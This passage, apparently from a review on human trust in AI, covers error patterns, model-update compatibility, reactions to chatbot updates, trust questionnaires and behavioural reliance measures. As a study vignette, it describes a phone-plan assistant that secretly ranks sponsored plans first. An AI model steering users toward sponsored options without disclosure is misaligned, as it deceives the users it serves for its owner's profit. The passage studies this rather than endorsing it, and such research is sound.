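| Errors among objects that fit | Errors among the rest | Best average score per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $3.20 |
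| 85% | 0% | $3.06 |
| 70% | 0% | $2.86 |
| 85% | 15% | $0.93 |

The share of players who made the right choice rose over the rounds in the first three conditions but stayed near 50% in the last. Someone who knew the description that players were supposed to discover would have chosen correctly at least 85% of the time in that condition, so the players had not learned it. They had little chance to learn it because, at 80% accuracy, about 14 of Marvin's 20 errors per 100 objects would have fallen outside the description.

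Bansal and colleagues also report that when Marvin erred on 70% of the objects that fitted, there were many rounds where its label was right but fewer than half the players accepted it. They take this as a sign that stochastic errors make it harder to trust Marvin and learn the boundary. Some of these refusals were probably sensible, though, because a player who can't tell which 30% of those labels are right should refuse them all.

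Each condition had only 25 players, recruited online, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. Some of the people they dropped may have been trying but never found the boundary, so the results could make learning look easier than it is.

In the game, Marvin is worth more when it is consistent, meaning that its errors fall in the same kinds of case. Two versions with the same accuracy can be worth $3.20 or 93 cents to a player who understands them, because errors that follow a pattern are easier to correct. But the game measures only reliance. Players never rated their trust, and one who knew exactly when to overrule Marvin may have had a low opinion of it.

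Outside the game, errors seldom follow such a simple rule. Han et al. (2026), in *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that users came to understand a speech translation system better with practice, especially if they knew some of the source language. They relied mainly on surface signs of error, which would not help them detect a fluent mistranslation. Little research has directly compared different patterns of AI errors, as *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) pointed out, so the evidence on how a pattern affects users still comes largely from simple tasks like Marvin's.

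### When a better model makes a worse team

Users who have learned where a system fails can lose the benefit of that knowledge when an update changes where it fails. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a classifier to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. An update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version starts making mistakes on elderly patients, for whom the doctor had learned to rely on it.

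Suppose the old version made 50 errors per 1,000 patients, all on young patients with low blood pressure, and the doctor caught every one. The new version makes 20, all on elderly patients, and the doctor no longer checks its predictions for them. The classifier makes 30 fewer errors, but the number the doctor misses rises from 0 to 20.

Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score:

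compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

If the old model was right in 80 cases and the new one is still right in 72 of them, the score is 72/80, or 0.9. A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. Correcting the old model's errors doesn't affect the score.

Marvin's payoffs show how much a player can lose with a score of 0.9. Suppose an update raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%, and a player who knew the old boundary perfectly keeps accepting the same kinds of label. The table shows what this player earns per 100 objects.

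| Old successes that survive | Compatibility | Earnings from old habits |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 80 | 1.00 | $3.20 |
| 72 of 80 | 0.90 | $1.60 |
| 65 of 80 | 0.81 | $0.20 |

Each label that turns from right to wrong costs the player 20 cents, because they lose 16 cents instead of earning 4. An update with a compatibility of 0.9 halves the player's earnings, even though Marvin is five percentage points more accurate. If the player learned the new boundary, they could earn $3.40.

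When Bansal and colleagues updated Marvin during the game, compatible updates raised players' scores, and incompatible ones lowered them even though Marvin had become more accurate. Both effects were in the direction expected from this arithmetic. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, writes that such teams eventually return to their earlier performance as people learn how the new version behaves, but warns that in a hospital the weeks before they recover could be dangerous.

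Developers can't count on getting compatible updates by default. On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce them. They proposed adding a penalty for new errors to the quantity that the training process tries to minimise. In its simplest form, the new quantity is

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

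When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. With a larger λ, the new model is correct on more of the cases the old one got right, but it is usually somewhat less accurate overall. Bansal's dissertation reports that the first gains in compatibility generally reduce accuracy less than later ones, so a developer can often gain some compatibility without losing much accuracy.

The compatibility score counts every case equally, even though an error on a kind of patient that a doctor sees daily matters more to that doctor than one on a kind they never see. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore fits the penalty to individual users. In one test, which treated groups such as husbands and wives as the "users", choosing a suitable version of the method for each group improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average. The gains varied widely, and some versions made the trade-off worse. The compatibility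 score also ignores whether the new errors follow a pattern. Eight new errors that all concern large blue squares are much easier to learn than eight scattered ones, but both produce a score of 0.9.

A model's accuracy can fall without any update because the cases change, so leaving a good model alone is not necessarily safer than updating it. Hatherley gives the example of a hospital whose neighbourhood becomes wealthier and whose new patients have different diseases from those in the training data. The model then starts to fail on kinds of cases where its users had learned to trust it, and they receive no release note to warn them.

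### Whether users notice

People could protect themselves from bad updates by checking whether the new version is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well people do this. The 280 participants corrected the moves of a simulated agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and tried to avoid lava. After each round of corrections, the researchers replaced the agent with one that agreed more closely with the participant's advice. Most participants then watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep.

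Some participants watched the two agents on the same board they had just corrected. When the new agent was worse across a range of boards, this group chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Another group watched the agents on the board where their scores differed most, and chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The researchers had told everyone that an update could make the agent worse.

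The first group was good at judging which agent did better on the board they saw, but an agent chosen to fit their corrections on that board could easily do worse on others. They were also about as satisfied with their demonstrations as the second group, so asking them whether the demonstration had helped would not have revealed the problem. The remedy has limited use because finding the most revealing board requires a way to score both versions, and a developer who can score them could test both on many boards and withhold the worse one.

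Even users who notice that a system has changed may not know how to respond. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters identical details for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The newer version may be better on average but still wrong about the second patient. Users can't tell why the two versions give different answers, a problem Hatherley calls update opacity. Most explanation methods don't help because they describe only the current version. A notice with new accuracy figures is too general to settle which diagnosis to believe. The doctor could face the same problem without an update by moving to a hospital that has trained its copy of the system on its own patients.

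Changes that users do notice may affect their trust without affecting their reliance. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) changed the explanations given with a model's advice during an update. This did not affect how likely people were to adopt the advice, but it could change how much they said they trusted the model, by changing how accurate they thought it was and how well its explanations fitted what they already knew.

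### Changed chatbots

Companies update chatbots often and don't always say what has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* documents one such update. On September 27, 2026, halfway through a month of daily tests, Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new version of its chatbot without stating which model it used. The chatbot's average score for the president's actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its stated confidence in those scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92. Both stayed at about the new level for the rest of the month.

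The average difference between two runs on the same day fell from 0.66 to 0.46, so the new version was more consistent when a user asked the same question twice in one day. But a user who compared an answer from mid-September with one from October would have found the chatbot less consistent than before. The new scores were also closer to those of other chatbots, which may or may not be an improvement.

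The best-documented reaction to an update came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days the company brought the old model back as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest on the social network X, and about 13% of them expressed dependence on the model for work. These users had learned GPT-4o's quirks, worked out how to prompt it and built routines around its outputs, and they complained that the update had made this effort worthless. An incompatible update causes Marvin players the same loss, but no compatibility score exists for a model's writing style.

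Twice as many posts, about 27%, expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one user wrote. Greater accuracy was unlikely to win that person over. Other users objected mainly to having no choice, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) likewise found that the protest went beyond the model to how companies should manage such changes. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that no published study had measured whether the newer models really were colder, and it concludes that empathy was not what changed.

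Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had joined a protest. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) used a broader sample of 668,063 posts from Reddit forums about chatbots and compared opinion before and after each new model. The table shows the percentage-point change in the shares of positive and negative posts for three releases.

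| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

After GPT-5 came out, complaints about inconsistent behaviour and worse performance became more common in posts. Opinion partly recovered with GPT-5.1, mostly because people complained less rather than because they became enthusiastic.

These figures are a poor guide to how well the models performed. DeepSeek R1 had the worst reception of any release in the study, although many people admired its abilities. Demand far exceeded its server capacity, and users complained about errors and downtime. Claude 4 launched alongside the general release of Claude Code, a programming tool, and much of the praise was for the tool. Opinion on Reddit also isn't the same as trust, and people who post there about chatbots are probably keener on the technology than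 most users.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and suggests that a new model may prompt users to experiment again with how they phrase requests. These users had chosen to switch, so they knew the model was different. A doctor whose classifier changes overnight may not know, and so may have no reason to start learning again.

People's judgements can also change when the model doesn't. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses votes from a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Among English prompts, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month for the same pairs of unchanged models. Changes to the site's design don't seem to explain the rise. If users' standards went up, as the title claims, people judged the same performance differently at different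 times, which the formula for trust doesn't allow. But voters may also have begun to ask harder questions, in which case the answers they saw were getting worse.

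## The twelve-item trust questionnaire and its rivals: what people's ratings measure

If people's standards can rise while a model stays the same, a rating depends on the person and the question as well as the system. Yet most research on trust relies on ratings. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. The most widely used questionnaire is a list of twelve statements from the 1990s.

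### From a list of words to twelve statements

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, wanted to base a questionnaire on what people mean by trust, because earlier ones had followed each researcher's own theory. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first judged whether 138 words were related to trust and described trust and distrust in their own words. Their answers yielded a list of 96 words.

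Next, 120 people rated how closely each word was related either to trust or to distrust. Some thought about automated systems, and others about people or about trust in general. The words most closely related to trust were the least related to distrust, with a correlation of −0.95 for automated systems. The researchers concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale.

Finally, 30 people each judged the similarity of all 435 possible pairs of 30 words. The researchers used a cluster analysis to group similar words and wrote a statement for each of twelve groups. "The system is reliable" represents a group that includes reliability, honesty, friendship and love, and "The system is deceptive" represents one that includes deception, lie, phony and cheat.

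Nobody in these studies rated an actual machine, and the researchers wrote that the scale still needed validation. They published it in a journal in 2000. By 2019 at least 100 reports had used it unaltered, according to Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*

Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five statements are negative and the other seven positive. To get a single score, researchers subtract each of the first five answers from 8 and average all twelve.

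Suppose someone thinks a tool is harmless but nearly useless, and marks 1 for every negative statement and 2 for every positive one. Negative statements are reverse-scored, so their score is (5 × 7 + 7 × 2)/12, or 4.08. That is slightly higher than the 4.00 they would get by marking the middle of the scale for everything, even though they have hardly any confidence in the tool.

Gutzwiller and colleagues found that the twelve-item questionnaire is skewed towards positive ratings. The wording may be one reason. Few people will call an ordinary tool "underhanded", and rejecting that description raises the trust score. The order of the statements could also contribute, because someone who has just denied that a machine is deceptive may be more willing to call it dependable.

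### One scale or two

The correlation of −0.95 describes how words are related, so it doesn't show whether someone who trusts a particular system a lot must distrust it very little. A driver could have confidence in a car's automatic steering and still be wary of it.

Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people, who each watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated car, and filled in the scale after each. The AI worked perfectly in one video and failed badly in the other. The failing chatbot said, for example, that the sky is brown, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

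The researchers then used factor analysis to test how many underlying quantities were needed to explain the pattern of people's answers. A single quantity running from distrust to trust fitted poorly. Two fitted better, though one of the three main measures of fit was still outside the recommended range. The correlation between people's trust and distrust scores was −0.70. Since this figure combines ratings of good and bad systems, the correlation among people who saw the same video was probably weaker.

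Positive feelings also correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17), while negative feelings were more closely related to distrust. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust. This would help researchers evaluating a bad system tell whether people actively distrust it or merely lack trust in it.

The second factor may be an artefact of the wording, though. All the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive, so if people are reluctant to agree with harsh statements, their answers would split into two factors even if they had only one attitude. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found the same two factors and could not rule out this explanation. They kept the single score because answers to all twelve statements were closely related.

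### Validation for current AI

McGrath and colleagues asked whether a scale designed for the automation of the 1990s works for newer systems. In two studies with 270 people each, participants read a short story about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that recommends phone plans, or a third application (a medical diagnosis app in the first study and an airline booking app in the second). The system in the story performed well or badly in the first study, and behaved with or without integrity in the second.

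Trust scores were 1.6 to 2.3 points higher for the better version of each system. The scale's internal consistency, meaning how closely answers to its different items agree, was 0.94 (Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1). Statistical models that included the trust score explained 70% to 88% of the variation in people's intention to use the system.

That is less impressive than it sounds. One of the questions about intention was whether participants would follow the system's recommendation, which is very close to asking whether they trust it. Participants were also answering about a hypothetical choice.

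Twelve statements are too many for repeated use, so the researchers picked the three that performed best, which are about having confidence in the system, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. They compared this short form with the full scale in two further samples of 182 and 180 people, about half of whom answered each version. The short form's internal consistency was 0.97, so the three items are almost the same question. It predicted intentions at least as well as the full scale, but the researchers had chosen the items partly because they correlated with intentions in the earlier studies.

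The table shows average scores from 1 to 7 for the phone-plan assistant.

| Story about the assistant | Full scale | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended a bad plan | 3.45 | 2.66 |
| Recommended a good plan | 5.05 | 5.22 |
| Put sponsored plans first without saying so | 3.19 | 2.92 |
| Ranked plans by quality | 4.79 | 5.30 |

Better performance raised trust by 1.6 points on the full scale and by about 2.6 on the short form. A likely reason is the full scale's negative statements. An assistant that recommends a plan with poor reception is incompetent but not deceptive, so people can rate it low on deception, which raises its score on the full scale. The gap between the two forms was much smaller for the assistant that hid its sponsorship.

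The short form has no item about integrity, yet scores on it were much lower for the assistant that hid its sponsorship. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the short form detects breaches of integrity. But the assistant in that story also performed badly, because the customer ended up with a plan that cost more than they needed to pay. The scores don't distinguish which of the two faults people minded.

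A high score also does not mean that someone uses AI well. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of measures of competence with generative AI, Verí (2026) treats both forms as measuring how users judge the system, not their skill in using it.

### What the rival scales count as trust

The main rival questionnaires differ in what they include in trust. Muir and Moray's items, from the pasteurisation experiments, are mostly about performance. Yang and colleagues used eight of them, including ones on whether the aid performs its function properly, whether it responds similarly to similar circumstances at different times, how predictable it is, and how much faith the user has in how well it will work in future.

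These items are a problem for testing whether accuracy and consistency determine trust. If a questionnaire asks how accurate and consistent a system seems, its scores will depend on accuracy and consistency almost by definition. The Jian scale has a milder form of this problem because it includes the words "reliable" and "dependable".

Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust scale, also from 2000, covers faith and personal attachment as well as reliability, technical competence and how well the user understands the system. People who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o might have scored very highly on attachment whatever they thought of its accuracy. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes a newer scale for generative AI that also draws on items about emotional trust between people.

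Other scales include moral qualities. *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* includes items stating that AI is honest and "cares about our well-being". The eight-item scale in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. The item scores are added to give a total from 0 to 80, so someone who believes what a chatbot tells them but fears for their data could get the same total as someone who doubts its answers but trusts it with their data.

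When people give a single trust rating, each person decides what trust includes. This avoids imposing a theory of trust, but two people who both answer 70 may be rating different things.

### Whether a machine can betray anyone

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting someone differs from merely relying on them because people who trust can be betrayed and not just disappointed. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have had the wrong time but no reason to feel betrayed. Much of what Lee and See call trust is what Baier calls reliance.

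On Baier's view, nobody can trust a juice pump in the full sense. The statement "The system is deceptive" is then false of every pump, so an operator who takes it literally will give even the worst pump the best possible score on that item.

The item makes more sense if "deceptive" only means misleading. The receiver on the Royal Majesty misled the ship's officers although nobody intended it to. Respondents may also be thinking of the people behind a system. A customer who learns that a phone-plan assistant put sponsored plans first could reasonably feel betrayed by the company that built it. Körber's 19-item questionnaire includes an item about such people, "The developers are trustworthy". The questionnaire appears in *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), part of the HRI Scale Database, a collection of scales for human-robot interaction.

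In studies by McGrath and colleagues, people's tendency to trust machines often predicted their trust in the AI system, but their general tendency to trust other people was mostly unrelated to it. This suggests that the scores mostly reflect something other than trust between people.

But respondents do seem to separate moral qualities from competence. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.966 between the benevolence and integrity that people attributed to an AI, so the researchers merged these two and kept competence separate. People apparently formed a general impression of whether the AI was well-meaning, without distinguishing kindness from honesty.

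It is harder to say whether a chatbot can itself deceive anyone, and respondents may disagree. Moral items are still useful for a system whose owner could profit from misleading its users. Averaging them with items about reliability is hard to justify, because a higher average could mean that people think the system works better or that they think better of its owner.

### Ratings during use

A questionnaire at the end of a session can't show when trust rose or fell. Yang and colleagues instead asked each participant for a single trust rating after each of 40 memory trials. The twelve-item Jian scale would have required 480 answers per participant, and the three-item form 120. The researchers acknowledge that one item may miss some aspects of trust.

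Frequent questions can also affect the answers. Someone who must rate an aid after every trial may watch its mistakes more closely or feel they ought to move the slider whenever something happens.

Physiological measures would avoid the interruption, but they are hard to interpret. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) note in *CRiDiT* that heart rate reflects stress but not necessarily trust. In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, people rated the risk of the faultless car at 39 out of 100 on average, and that of the faultless chatbot at 8. A passenger's pulse might therefore rise even in a car they trusted.

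Scharowski and colleagues also cite brain-imaging studies that link trust to brain areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss. These findings support treating trust and distrust as distinct, but they don't provide a way to measure how much someone trusts a given system. Researchers would have to compare a bodily signal with ratings or behaviour before using it to measure trust, so the signal would have some of the same problems as those measures.

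### Three instruments, the same people

After the last memory trial, participants in the experiment by Yang and colleagues also completed the Jian scale and the Muir and Moray items. The table shows average trust in each of the three aids, with every instrument on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Aid's accuracy | Single rating | Jian scale | Muir and Moray items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
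| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

People who used the aid that was 80% accurate gave it 73.8 on the single rating and about 20 points less on either questionnaire, although they were rating the same experience. For each extra percentage point of accuracy, trust rose by 1.32 points on the single rating, 0.77 on the Jian scale and 1.00 on the Muir and Moray items.

The estimated effect of accuracy on trust is therefore 70% larger on the single rating than on the Jian scale. On the single rating, most of the increase in trust comes between 70% and 80% accuracy, as if accuracy had diminishing returns, while on both questionnaires most of it comes between 80% and 90%. This difference in the shape of the curve could be due to chance because so few people used each aid, but it is a reason to be cautious about interpreting a curve from a single instrument.

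The slope may be smaller on the Jian scale because some of its items have little to do with a memory aid. Participants had to say, for example, whether the aid "provides security" and whether it was underhanded. If answers to seven of the twelve items rose with accuracy as steeply as the single rating did, and answers to the other five did not change, the slope would be 1.32 × 7/12, or 0.77. This matches the observed slope but may be a coincidence, since the paper does not report answers to individual items.

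A steeper slope doesn't make an instrument better. The statistical evidence that accuracy affected trust was slightly stronger with the Muir and Moray items than with the single rating. People gave more accurate aids higher trust ratings on all three instruments, but the size of the increase, which a formula has to specify, differed between them.

### A trust score of 70 and an accuracy of 70%

Subtracting a system's accuracy from people's trust score can give opposite answers about how well calibrated their trust is, depending on the instrument. On the single rating, trust in the 80% aid was 6 points below its accuracy, the smallest gap for any of the three aids. On the Jian scale, the same people's trust in that aid was 26 points below its accuracy, the largest gap.

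Subtracting accuracy from a trust score, or the reverse, doesn't work because the two numbers are in different units. An accuracy of 70% means that 70 answers in 100 are right. A trust score of 70 means that someone put a mark 70% of the way along a line from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", or gave a particular mix of answers about integrity, security and familiarity. Those answers give no reason to think that 70 is the right score for a system that is right 70% of the time.

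Even the conversion to a common range is arbitrary. An average of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 becomes 71% if it is divided by 7, but 67% if 1 is first subtracted and the result is divided by 6. It is also not obvious that trust should equal accuracy. A film recommender with 90% accuracy may deserve a lot of trust, while a system that decides whether a mole needs a biopsy may deserve very little at the same accuracy.

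Ventura and colleagues rescaled people's trust in the skin-lesion system and compared it with several performance indicators. Trust in individual predictions was closest to the model's accuracy. Scores on a 30-item questionnaire were most often close to its recall, the share of actual melanomas it identified. They warn that these matches may be due to chance. With several indicators to choose from, a score in the 70s is likely to be near one of them.

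Ding and colleagues built a chatbot that subtracts a trustworthiness score from a trust score while people use it. It calculates the trust score, which runs from 0 to 1, mainly from whether the user accepts its outputs, and the trustworthiness score from an observer's notes. If the trust score is higher by more than a set threshold, the chatbot flags over-trust and issues a warning. After 15 sessions, the researchers concluded that the comparison should use the underlying evidence instead of the two scores.

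One alternative is to ask people what percentage of a system's answers they expect to be right, as Biswas and colleagues did. That estimate can be compared directly with the system's actual accuracy because both are in the same units. Participants in the skin-lesion study may have been giving something like this estimate when they rated their trust, since those ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with their estimates of accuracy. But an estimate of accuracy doesn't measure whether someone would be willing to depend on the system when a mistake could hurt them.

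The test for warranted trust that Jacovi and colleagues proposed also avoids the problem of units, because it compares changes in trust instead of levels. If a task has known payoffs, an experimenter can also calculate how confident a user needs to be before accepting a prediction. Marvin's players should have accepted a label whenever its chance of being right was above 80%, and an experimenter can check whether they did without asking for a trust rating.

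## Accepting and rejecting advice: trust read from behaviour

Instead of asking for trust ratings, many researchers record what people do with a system's advice. In the usual experiment, a person answers a question, sees the system's answer and then answers again, as Yin and colleagues' participants did with the speed dates. Without the first answer, a researcher can't tell whether someone who agreed with the system followed its advice or would have given that answer anyway.

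### Agreement, switching and weight on advice

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for two measures that Yin and colleagues also used:

agreement = final answers that match the system's / all final answers

switching = answers changed to match the system's / first answers that differed from the system's

Agreement can be high just because the person and the system think alike. Switching leaves out the cases where they agreed from the start.

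For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves towards the system's recommendation:

weight on advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose someone guesses that a flight will be 20 minutes late, the system predicts 40 minutes, and they settle on 30. Their weight on advice is 10/20, or 0.5. It would be 0 if they had ignored the system and 1 if they had adopted its prediction. The formula uses the size of the change but not its direction, so someone who lowered their estimate to 10 would also score 0.5. The best weight depends on how accurate the person and the system are.

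None of these measures considers whether the advice is right, so researchers also calculate two error rates:

over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 two-option questions with advice that is right on 80 of them. Ana accepts the advice on 64 of the 80 questions where it is right and 16 of the 20 where it is wrong, while Ben accepts it on 70 and 10.

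| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Over-reliance | 16/20 = 80% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Under-reliance | 16/80 = 20% | 10/80 = 12.5% |
| Final answers right | 68 | 80 |

Ana and Ben agree with the system equally often, but Ana accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, so she could have done as well by choosing at random which 80 pieces to accept. Ben can sometimes tell good advice from bad, but he would still have got 80 answers right if he had accepted everything, with an over-reliance of 100%.

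### Advice that matches the first answer

Ben's over-reliance of 50% seems to mean that the system misled him ten times, but he may have accepted those wrong answers because he had already chosen them himself. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that exclude such coincidences. They count only the cases in which either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions, which amount to:

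relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Someone who always told good advice from bad would score 100% on both.

Suppose Ana and Ben each got 60 first answers right, 50 of them on questions where the system was right and 10 where it was wrong. Each then disagreed with the system 40 times, and it was right in 30 of those cases. If neither of them ever dropped an answer that the system agreed with, their scores are:

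| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | 20/40 = 50% | 20/40 = 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | 14/30 = 47% | 20/30 = 67% |
| Relative self-reliance | 4/10 = 40% | 10/10 = 100% |

All ten wrong answers that Ben accepted were his own first answers. He never abandoned a right answer because of the system's advice, whereas Ana did so six times.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based only on features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people tended to have high relative AI reliance and low relative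 self-reliance, and raising the stakes made no significant difference to either.

A single combined score can hide this problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. Yet people correctly overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a non-significant difference. If most of the advice is right, people who follow it more often will get a higher overall score, even if they are no better at spotting errors.

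### What a rational user would have done

Accepting wrong advice can be a sensible decision. The inspectors in the glass factory should have always followed the warning light, which was right 70% of the time, but their over-reliance would then have been 100% because they would have accepted all of its wrong advice.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with a rational user who has the same information. They treat each decision as a choice between the person's first answer and the system's. A person's reliance level is how often they choose the system's answer when the two differ. The framework then compares four average scores:

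- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the system or always keeping one's first answer.
- The rational benchmark is the score of someone who correctly judges, from everything visible in each case, which of the two answers is more likely to be right.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score that such a person could get with the same reliance level as the real user.
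- The actual score is what the real user achieved.

The gap between the rational benchmark and the actual score has two parts:

reliance loss = (rational benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (rational benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (rational benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Both are expressed as shares of what a rational user could gain by combining the two sets of answers.

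Suppose Ana and Ben earn a point for each right answer. The system alone would earn 80 and their first answers 60, so the baseline is 80. If the questions contain enough clues to settle every disagreement correctly, a rational user would earn 90, missing only the ten questions that both the person and the system got wrong. This user would side with the system in 30 of the 40 disagreements, a reliance level of 75%.

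Ana and Ben both have a reliance level of 50%. A rational user limited to 20 switches would use them all on questions where the system was right, keep the ten initial answers that were right when the system was wrong, and earn 80 points.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance loss | (90 − 80)/10 = 1.0 | (90 − 80)/10 = 1.0 |
| Discrimination loss | (80 − 68)/10 = 1.2 | (80 − 80)/10 = 0 |

By this standard, both rely on the system too little, although the usual measure gives them over-reliance rates of 80% and 50%. Ben only needs to follow the system more often, and learning how accurate it is might lead him to do so. Ana also needs to learn which of its answers to accept.

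These results depend on how informative the clues are. If nothing in the questions helped to settle disagreements, a rational user would follow the system every time and earn 80, the same as the baseline. Researchers usually have to estimate the rational benchmark, because each case in an experiment may be different. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by treating the observed outcomes as if a rational user could have known them, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases.

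Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with help from a system about as accurate as they were. People and the system did better together than either did alone, but adding explanations didn't improve results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the system more often than a rational user would, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the wrong pieces of advice, so making people generally more sceptical would have helped little.

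In the second experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The system was so much better at this than they were that even a rational user would have gained little from the human answers. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and the system together could do better than the system alone.

In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction first had a smaller reliance loss than those who saw the system's prediction immediately, but a slightly larger discrimination loss. So asking people to predict first may change the behaviour researchers want to measure. People who use such systems at work often see the advice straight away, so their reliance may differ from what researchers measure in the usual experiment.

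The framework does not cover final estimates that fall between the person's and the system's. It also does not show whether discrimination loss comes from people misjudging the system or misjudging themselves.

### Different names for the same decision

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of classifying these decisions. Ten experiments used what the reviewers call the traditional view, comparing only the advice and the final answer. Another ten used the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used the dominance view, judging whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. The table shows how each view labels cases where either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both.

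| What the person did | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
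| Dropped a right answer after wrong advice | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

The first row is the most confusing, because the same good decision counts as "appropriate reliance" in one view and a kind of "over-reliance" in another. Measures with the same name can also have different formulas. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of right first answers changed to wrong ones, divided by the number of initial disagreements. By that definition, Ana's over-reliance is 15% (6/40) instead of 80%, and Ben's is zero instead of 50%. The appendix also prints the fraction for weight on advice upside down. Given these discrepancies, anyone comparing figures from different papers should check how each was calculated.

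Attempts to improve reliance had mixed results in the review, with positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six. Second opinions had positive effects, as did cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before they accept the advice. Difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the system had negative effects. Explanations based on examples or features had no effect overall, and showing the system's uncertainty had none either.

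These counts give small and large experiments equal weight and combine results from different measures. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, and seven used simulated AI, so the results may not apply to experts using real systems at work.

### Whether ratings predict behaviour

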